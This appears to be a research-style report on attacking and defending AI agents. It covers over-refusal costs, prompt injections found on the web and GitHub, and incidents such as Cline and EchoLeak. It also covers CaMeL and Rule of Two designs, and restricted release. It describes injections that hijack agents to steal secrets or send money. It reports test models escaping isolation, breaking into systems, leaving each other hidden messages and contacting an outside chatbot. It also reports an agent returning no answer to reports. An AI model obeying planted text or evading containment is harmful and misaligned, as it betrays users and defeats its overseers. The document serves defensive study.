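Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people. On a hypothetical service with 100 million harmless requests a day, lowering the rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would cut wrongful refusals from 380,000 to 50,000 a day. That reduction probably matters more to users than the saving in computing.

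Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a filter for such requests can be strict without annoying many users. Hacking requests are harder to filter because defenders and attackers ask for much the same help. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure includes requests that were rightly caught, and when the safeguards triggered, users still got an answer from the older model.

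Fable 5.1 interferes less with defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on a programming benchmark than the same model with looser safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The safeguards therefore make the product less capable even for customers who never attack anything, and those customers might not notice.

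### Whether patching caused the improvement

Newer models' greater resistance to attack seems more likely to come from deliberate work by developers than from greater intelligence. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks in AISI's tests. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5 but resisted Shade much better. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

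That work includes much more than patching. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Their successor followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A new release can change the model, its training and its safeguards at once. The success rates therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from fixing observed attacks, how much from attacks the company invented itself, and how much from better general training.

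The releases are 10 to 12 weeks apart, so a fix that had to wait for the next model could give attackers more than two months to exploit a flaw. Developers can update a filter separately, and Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that one example of a new jailbreak is enough for a useful update. A company can also replace a model mainly to improve its security, as OpenAI did with its retrained Atlas agent, but that release doesn't show how quickly this can be done.

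Some of the measured improvement may come from familiarity with the tests. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, so these companies know the kinds of attack it contains. A company that trains its models on similar attacks will tend to improve more on that test than against unfamiliar attackers. Gray Swan limits this problem by holding new contests and adding attacks from them, and Anthropic keeps the scenarios in its browser test out of training.

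The results can also be biased in the other direction, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, and those models later look worse than models that did not take part. Anthropic now leaves the contest models out of its comparisons. This makes the comparisons fairer, but the remaining models have not yet faced hundreds of people trying to break them specifically, as a popular product eventually will.

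### Models that nobody can recall

All these fixes require the developer to control the running system. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer can publish a safer version later, but can't change or withdraw the copies people already have. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

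The deploy-and-patch loop hardly works against jailbreaks of such a model. The developer doesn't see the attacks and has no accounts to close, and a user who wants forbidden answers has no reason to install an update. *T* has no limit in the formula for the cost per use, so even a jailbreak that took 700 hours to find would eventually cost almost nothing per use if enough people kept using the same copy.

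The situation is better for prompt injection, because the person running the model is usually the one an attack harms. A company that uses an open-weight model to read its email has a good reason to install a safer version or add a filter. It is in much the same position as anyone running ordinary software, and may likewise be slow to update.

Open-weight models also weaken the protection of closed ones. People have found jailbreaks on small open-weight models that then worked on the leading commercial systems, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. Attackers can therefore test their attacks in private, as Cutwail's customers did with SpamAssassin. However, the developer of a closed model can search the same open-weight models for jailbreaks first.

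## Attacks observed in the wild and incident reports

A developer can patch only the attacks that somebody notices. Experiments can't show how many attacks go unnoticed, because the experimenters know which ones they sent. Several teams have therefore searched websites, emails and bug reports for prompt injections that other people had planted. They found thousands, but most of the people who planted them were not trying to steal anything.

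### Searches of the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest published count of prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also used two services that scan machines connected to the internet. After removing tutorials, news articles and other false alarms, they had 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of those injections, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, or about ten per million addresses.

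More than half of the injections (8,894) were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce random numbers or other nonsense. 4,093 were meant to keep AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Some had more than one purpose. Only 1,521 promoted a business, person or source, and 13 were meant to extract confidential data.

Website operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, while comments and other user contributions accounted for less than 2%. Much of what these searches count as prompt injection is therefore protest by website owners against AI companies that collect their text. This helps explain why the injections last so long. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

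Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by having them summarise the affected pages, supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate rose to 8% for small models that received a page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts are hidden from human readers. In six cases a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether injections could spoil a summary and didn't cover agent actions such as sending money.

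Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people then checked the results. Google found many pranks, some attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of injections meant to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying numbers, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not measure how many injections worked, though it thought those meant to delete files were unlikely to succeed. Attackers had made little use of the methods for stealing data that researchers published in 2025.

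Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used records from the company's monitoring and described 12 cases in detail. Nonsense output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2%. Unit 42 gives no total either, and its figure for attempts to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in a chart.

Unit 42 described two websites with instructions for visiting agents to send $5,000 to an attacker's account. Its most elaborate case, from December 2025, was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to get an automated reviewer to approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real review system.

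Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten injections from live websites, including attempts at fraud and at stealing the keys that programs use to access paid services. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the reuse of templates on different websites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found. But people also copy jokes and protests from each other, so a shared template is weak evidence of organised crime.

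These searches probably make attackers look cruder than they are. A search for well-known phrases would miss an attack written like the routine office email that OpenAI described. Common Crawl also contains no private email and little social media. In addition, a website can show an injection to AI agents while sending a harmless page to the archive.

### Hidden text used for marketing

Some companies use hidden instructions to get AI assistants to recommend them. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included health and finance. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company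 as a trusted source.

All 31 were genuine businesses, and one of them sold security products. Free software makes the technique about as easy as installing a plugin.

Training a model to trust its user more than a web page does not help here, because the company's instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. If the assistant saves the instruction, its advice may remain biased long after the user has forgotten the click. Microsoft did not measure how often this happened. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. This suggests some fixes worked, although Microsoft was judging its own product.

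A marketer can make money from an injection more easily than a thief can, because the customer pays willingly. But a marketer also has a name and a reputation, so, as with spam-advertised shops, it may be easier to put pressure on the business than to recognise every version of its injected text.

### Attacks on coding agents

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, avoided the problem with searching for known phrases. They studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. Many projects use AI agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes, and some of these agents can run commands or have access to passwords. Anyone with an account can write a bug report for them to read. People can also include comments in the text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent usually receives.

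Nakibly and Babo looked for such hidden text in 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, two-thirds of them from June to September 2026. They found 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems, most of them from projects giving instructions to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

These attackers were much more purposeful than most people who plant injections on the web. Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal passwords or other secrets, and 19 targeted projects run by six well-known technology companies. Nine mentioned the internal tools or settings of the agent they targeted, so the attackers had studied it first. One attacker posted the same request twice, disguising it the second time to get past filters, which is a small example of an adaptive attack outside the laboratory.

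Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works, and the typical account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because these services can receive real secrets and a project cannot check a stranger's motives.

To test whether the attacks could work, each was tried once on five current models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, obeyed eight of the 43 (19%). The other four models obeyed none, but with only 43 attempts per model, each one's true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Luna's result matters because a project with thousands of bug reports has good reason to choose a cheap model. The most capable Claude model in the test obeyed none partly because it returned no answer to 22 of the 43 reports. Returning no answer protects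 the project's passwords, but it would also let an attacker stop the agent from doing its job.

On November 10, 2026, the text of 34 attacks was still online, and only one of the attacked projects had removed an attack. Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, had received four attacks between March and August, and agents could still read all four. Some projects had closed the reports containing the attacks without deleting the text. Their staff may have noticed the attacks and thought them harmless, but anyone reading the reports on GitHub in the usual way would have seen nothing suspicious.

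### The Cline compromise

An attack on Cline, a popular AI coding tool, shows what can happen when a bug report takes over an agent. In December 2025, Cline's developers assigned an agent to sort bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an outsider could use a bug report to control this agent and reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, received no adequate response and published it on February 9. Within an hour of publication, Cline removed the agent, which it had introduced about seven weeks earlier, but it failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On February 17 somebody used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without users' permission. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it about eight hours later.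 OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the same access could have delivered a program that stole users' passwords.

The loop of deploying, observing and patching failed here even though someone had noticed the flaw and the first repair took less than an hour. Cline left a detailed warning unanswered for more than five weeks and then repaired only part of the damage. Publication finally got the agent removed, but it may also have helped attackers, the trade-off that worried Rescorla.

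Similar attacks followed on other projects. Of the 43 attacks Nakibly and Babo found, 17 targeted agents that sort bug reports, all in March 2026 or later. These attacks show that removing one project's agent left the same opportunity elsewhere. The timing doesn't prove that the attackers were copying the Cline case, because the records are less complete before June and more projects were adopting such agents.

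### EchoLeak and the July 2026 disclosures

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential information by sending an employee an email. The leak could happen later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

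Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and by June Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said it knew of no customers who had been harmed. The loop worked well in that researchers apparently found the flaw before attackers did, but five months is a long time to leave open a route into companies' private documents.

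Related flaws appeared both before and after EchoLeak. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a survey of attacks by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), includes a malicious email from August 2024 that could make the same Microsoft assistant reveal login codes. It also includes GeminiJack, from December 2025, in which an attacker could extract data from Google's assistant for businesses by sharing a document or calendar invitation. Microsoft's repair did not protect Google's customers. The programming errors may have differed, but in each case an assistant that could read confidential files was also reading text from strangers.

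In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. One team, from Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Users could start any of nine built-in tasks with a click, but the agent didn't check that a person had clicked. So another browser extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

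This flaw is easier to fix than most prompt injections, because software can check whether a click is genuine without interpreting any text. The attack also takes more effort than sending an email, since the victim must first install the attacker's extension.

### Attacks with several stages, and criminal tools

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 attacks and research demonstrations from 2023 to January 2026. They divided an attack into seven possible stages, from getting text into the model's input to causing the final harm. In between, an attacker may override the model's restrictions, explore the system, make the attack persist, control it remotely or spread it to other systems.

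By their table, 22 of the 36 attacks went through at least four stages, though their summary says "at least twenty-one". None went through more than five. They argue that prompt injection has developed from a simple trick into something like malware:

| Period | Attacks reviewed | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) |

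The table supports that view for the change after 2023, when researchers began to demonstrate attacks that could persist or spread. The rise from 58% to 71% could easily be chance. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent than simple ones. The table therefore shows what skilled people have managed to do rather than what a typical attacker does.

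The first financial loss in Brodt and colleagues' collection is $47,000, which an AI agent called Freysa handed over in November 2024. The agent was part of a public game in which players paid for each message they sent, and the money was the prize for persuading it to release the funds. Brodt and colleagues call this a heist, but nobody's savings were stolen. The game does show that people will keep attacking if the reward is large enough.

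Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This suggests that some of them expect to make money from it. Ready-made tools also reduce the skill an attacker needs, as rented botnets did for spammers.

### How reports distort the picture

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on reporting bias. The researchers collected 253 reports about AI agents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 of their records, and sources contradicted two more. For example, one headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

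Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 had caused harm outside a test and 89 were researchers' demonstrations on real products. The rest came from developers' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns. The two main groups look completely different:

| | Harm outside a test | Researchers' demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| No attacker involved | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

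Prompt injection caused the problem in 85% of the demonstrations involving agents, but in only 3% of the reports of actual harm. In most of the harmful cases, an agent made a mistake while doing its assigned work, such as deleting a database that it had confused with a test copy.

Both groups are biased samples. Researchers look for prompt injections, and a surprising one can earn them a bounty or publicity. Many also work for companies that sell protection, including Unit 42, Forcepoint and Radware, which employs Nakibly and Babo. Their demonstrations make prompt injection look like a larger share of actual harms than it is.

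Reports of actual harm have the opposite bias, because they depend on a victim noticing. The owner of a deleted database finds out quickly, but a company may never learn that an assistant has sent a copy of a document to a stranger. Of the 72 incidents outside tests, 32 involved data loss, the most common harm, and only ten involved data disclosure. Among the 76 demonstrated prompt injections, disclosure was the most common result, with 44 cases. Prompt injection is therefore especially suited to causing the kind of harm that victims are least likely to report.

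### Little to gain, or attacks that nobody sees

Prompt injection has caused few recorded injuries. This may be because attackers have had little to gain so far, or because they are succeeding without anyone noticing.

Google favours the first explanation. It says attackers weigh costs against benefits and used to regard these attacks as exotic and difficult, and that even a hijacked AI system often did not carry out their instructions reliably. The searches fit this account. If stealing data through web pages were already easy and profitable, Khodayari and colleagues would probably have found more than 13 attempts among 15,387 injections, even though their search missed the subtler ones.

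Newer models have also made attacks less reliable. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them. When an instruction from an untrusted source had caused the original incident, the models repeated the harm in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 28% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) of runs. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses can't count on success, but 28% is far above the break-even rate for a free attack on a valuable target.

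Unseen attacks are most plausible in data theft and biased advice. The contest described by Dziemian showed that an agent can carry out an attack and then give its user a normal-looking reply. A victim who later discovers that a password has leaked may blame phishing or an infected computer. A company that investigates may not have kept a record of everything its agent read. Microsoft said it knew of no EchoLeak victims, but that is reassuring only to the extent that its records would have revealed them.

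With so few recorded cases, any estimate of the total number of harmful prompt injections depends heavily on the share that victims notice and report, which nobody has measured. The two in Wang and colleagues' collection suggest about four in total if victims notice and report half of them, and about 2,000 if they report one in 1,000.

Theft of money is harder to miss than theft of data. A person whose account is short by $5,000 will usually notice, even without knowing that an AI agent made the payment. Journalists and researchers also readily report such stories, and Wang and colleagues' collection includes an agent that transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet by mistake. If attackers were regularly emptying accounts through prompt injection, some cases should have come to light by now. A lack of profitable opportunities therefore explains the small number of known thefts of money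 better than underreporting does. We can infer much less from the small number of known data thefts.

So the assumption that attacks will be noticed is reasonable for damage that users can see, such as missing money or deleted files, but doubtful for stolen data. Companies could test it by leaving fake passwords where their agents can read them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a password, so an attempt to log in with one would reveal a leak that the agent's user had missed.

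## Limiting damage by design and restricting release

Decoy passwords help a developer detect a theft, but they don't prevent it. A developer who expects to miss some attacks can also build an agent so that hijacking it achieves little, for example by giving it no way to send documents to strangers. Where one successful attack could be catastrophic, the developer can restrict who uses the system until there is better evidence about it. Both approaches are meant to keep losses tolerable even when nobody has seen the attack before.

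### No parameterised query for language models

David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection in December 2025, after noticing that many web security specialists assumed the two were alike. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query, so a parameterised query can keep instructions and data separate. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce.

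On this view, filters that detect injections, training that prioritizes the user's instructions, and markers around outside text all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C recommends some of these methods because they make attacks harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Low attack success rates in tests don't refute this, because it is a claim about guarantees. Fable 5.1 resisted about 99.9% of single attempts in Gray Swan's fixed test, but nobody can predict which text will get through.

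David C also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but its use peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to bring about better defaults. Web developers could at least adopt a complete remedy, but developers of AI agents don't have one.

The advice is therefore to limit an agent's actions with ordinary software, which doesn't have to judge whether a text is malicious. Under one simple rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger may not read your inbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's email may not read it either. An attacker who hijacked the assistant would gain no new privileges. But the assistant would also be much less useful,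 because answering a stranger often means checking a calendar or older messages.

Businesses that give an agent an employee's password do almost the opposite of limiting damage by design. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, lets an agent read strangers' text and still use powerful tools. One model decides what to do and another does the reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate this with a plan that finds Bob's email address in some messages and tells him about a meeting at 3pm. The agent would work as follows:

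1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, gets Bob's address from them and sends him the text "Meeting at 3pm". It never sees the messages.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The software stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits these labels.
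5. Before sending the message, the software checks the labels against the developer's rules and either allows the action or blocks it.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction for AI systems to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may well follow it, but that model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does so. Rewording the message doesn't help the attacker, because the model that writes the program never receives it.

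The attacker can still tamper with the data. If the planted text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, Bob's message goes there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows in a similar case that an injection cannot change the subject or body of the email, while the recipient's address keeps its "untrusted" label.

A developer could therefore forbid messages to any address with that label, which is one of the rules Nikolaou and colleagues give. This rule would stop the misdirected message, but it would also stop the legitimate one, because Bob's real address came from the same untrusted messages. The agent would have to look Bob up in the user's contacts or ask the user to confirm the address. CaMeL gives developers a reliable way to enforce such rules, but they still have to decide how strict to make them.

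CaMeL also checks each rule only when the program reaches the relevant step, so an agent may do a lot of work before a rule blocks it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It works out the possible orders of the steps and tests them against rules, such as a ban on sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from tainted data. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can write a new program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

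### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as keeping the agent's choice and order of tools within a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information, so outside text can't add a step. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which makes the guarantee much closer to a parameterised query than to a filter that catches 99% of attacks.

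But outside text can still influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. If the plan is to accept invitations from customers and decline all others, the agent will accept one from a stranger who convincingly claims to be a customer. The quarantined model can also write a false summary, which the user may believe.

CaMeL treats the user's prompt as trusted, so it doesn't protect against attacks contained in that prompt. It would not stop a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, or the marketing buttons that Microsoft found, which insert their instructions into the user's prompt.

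The guarantee also covers only a single agent, and many businesses now use systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague called Julie a summary of some applications. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handles messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

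They showed that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text can fail in this way, even if every agent is secure by itself. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and uses software to keep anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel.

They tested both versions on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 949 planted attacks per model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

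| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 did as well without CaMeL as with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the best models no longer need such protection, because stronger adaptive attacks might succeed where these failed. In Anthropic's tests, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from about 3% to 91% when only the attacker improved. A better attacker could also find more false data to feed a CaMeL agent, but still couldn't add a step to the agent's plan.

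### How many tasks the agent can still do

A CaMeL agent has to write its program before it reads any of the material. It needs the format of each tool's results in advance, and it works poorly when the right next step depends on what it reads. If a user asks it to "do whatever this email says", the planning model has almost no information from which to write the program.

On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. An agent that completed 80 of 100 tasks without protection would therefore complete about 55 with multi-CaMeL given the average reduction, or about 66 given the reduction for the two strongest models.

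That loss is hard to justify for an assistant that can do no worse than make a bad restaurant booking, but easier to justify for an agent that can move a company's money. Filters can also reduce performance. In Nasr and colleagues' study, PIGuard lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 35 points on a different set of tasks, without guaranteeing security. The smaller loss for stronger models suggests that CaMeL may reduce performance less as models get better at planning, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

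### Three powers that an agent should not combine

Developers can get some of the same protection from a much simpler rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant text that makes such an agent fetch the data and send it out. If the agent lacks any one of the three, this theft fails however persuasive the text is.

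Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it also covers damage. An agent that deletes a company's files on a stranger's instructions has changed a sensitive system, even though it hasn't sent anything out.

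Under the rule, the developer of an email assistant has three options. The assistant can read only messages from trusted senders. It can run without access to real private data, which is useful mainly for testing. Or it can read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, unless the user approves the draft. Meta adds that an agent can sometimes switch between such configurations during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

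These limits reduce the loss from each successful attack, which a lower attack success rate may leave unchanged. If the hypothetical email assistant faces 2,000 malicious emails a year and 1% succeed, cutting the average loss per successful attack from $100 to $10 lowers the yearly loss from $2,000 to $200, which is less than the assistant is worth.

In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley objects that people don't yet appreciate how much this restricts agents. Much useful office work needs all three powers. An agent that pays suppliers has to read their invoices, see the company's accounts and send money. If the agent can't do one of these, a person has to do part of the job.

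Meta replies that an agent may have all three if a person, or some other reliable check, supervises it. The burden of supervision depends on what needs approval. If a user sends 20 emails a day through an assistant and takes five seconds to check each one, approval takes about ten hours a year. If only the two emails a day that go to new recipients need approval, it takes about one hour. Payments to new accounts are rarer still, and few people would want an agent to make them unsupervised anyway.

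The reply is weaker for agents that work in the background. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into the rule because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that users may approve requests blindly. Someone who has approved 500 harmless drafts is unlikely to read the next one closely, and an attacker can make a malicious draft look routine, so approval works best when the agent rarely asks for it. For background agents, CaMeL is the better option when the task can be planned in advance, since it lets an agent hold all three powers and controls how data moves between them.

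Users can also break the rule without realising it. Even if a company designs its assistant carefully, a user may connect it to a private mailbox, a web browser and a messaging service from three different suppliers. Willison points out that none of those suppliers can prevent the combination.

### Keeping a dangerous model from most people

Limiting a model's tools does little when the dangerous output is text, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Once a user has the instructions, patching the model can't undo the disclosure. Developers who fear this kind of harm can restrict who uses the model.

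OpenAI has restricted release in some form since its early models. GPT-3, for example, began as a private beta. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, the framework also required safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Company leaders make these decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee.

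Astra was the first model to reach that level. Besides the two-week pause in part of its training in August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra only with stronger safeguards.

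The company described its wider system in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, explains how protection changes as a model moves towards the public:

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
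| Use by employees | Ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Products for individuals and organisations | Training, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI reviews safety between stages and can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release. OpenAI's chief executive promised researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

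OpenAI reserves some abilities for people it has vetted, including cyber defenders in its Daybreak programme and life scientists in its Rosalind programme. Vetting helps partly because fewer people have access. If one user in a million would try to misuse a model to build a weapon, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a programme with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including one, even if the vetting kept nobody out. A vetted user also has more to lose from being caught than someone with a free account, which makes trying again riskier. An attacker might still steal a vetted user's password, so the developer has to keep watching for misuse.

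Vetting excludes some people who may need the model for defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving defenders advanced AI during a brief "defender's window", so that they can fix weaknesses before hacking ability becomes widely available. That is a good reason to admit many defenders quickly. It also means that restricting access mostly gives defenders more time, since other developers will eventually offer similar abilities, perhaps with fewer safeguards.

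OpenAI has also raised the possibility of releasing what a model produces while keeping the model private. A company could, for example, publish security fixes that its model had found. Attackers would then be unable to prompt the model. This is the most secure way to share the benefits of a dangerous model, but it works only for benefits that the developer can produce in advance.

### When the restricted model causes the harm

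Restricting release protects the public only if the restricted model stays contained. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards reduced to show what the models could do. The main one was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models had used an internal service for storing software components to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

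This happened before any release, so no release policy could have prevented it. OpenAI responded mainly by changing its design. It cut its research computers off from the internet at several levels and began using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

On September 20 an agent in training used a badly configured part of the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this removes most of the delay only if the person checking the alarm gives the order promptly.

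Both cases show that even a system built solely for containment can leave open routes its designers overlooked. Neither involved an outside attacker, so they aren't evidence of how well the new defences would work against one.

### What the loop still has to learn

Both alternatives still depend on learning from failures, though of a different kind. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers showed that a prompt injection could steal data. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the route the data could leave by. This followed the usual loop of release, attack and patch, but closing a route stops every injection that relies on it, so an attacker has to find another route and can't just reword the message.

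Routes are also easier to list than texts, though some are easy to miss. An agent can leak data by sending an email, but also by loading an image from an attacker's website or showing the user a link to click. Peters-Gill and colleagues found another route in the requests that agents send each other. Designers may keep finding missed routes for years, especially if they keep adding tools, just as OpenBSD's developers kept finding ordinary flaws. A developer who relies on design therefore still needs tests, monitors and reports from outsiders. The developer also needs to hear when the rules block harmless tasks, because users who find an agent too restrictive may turn the rules off.

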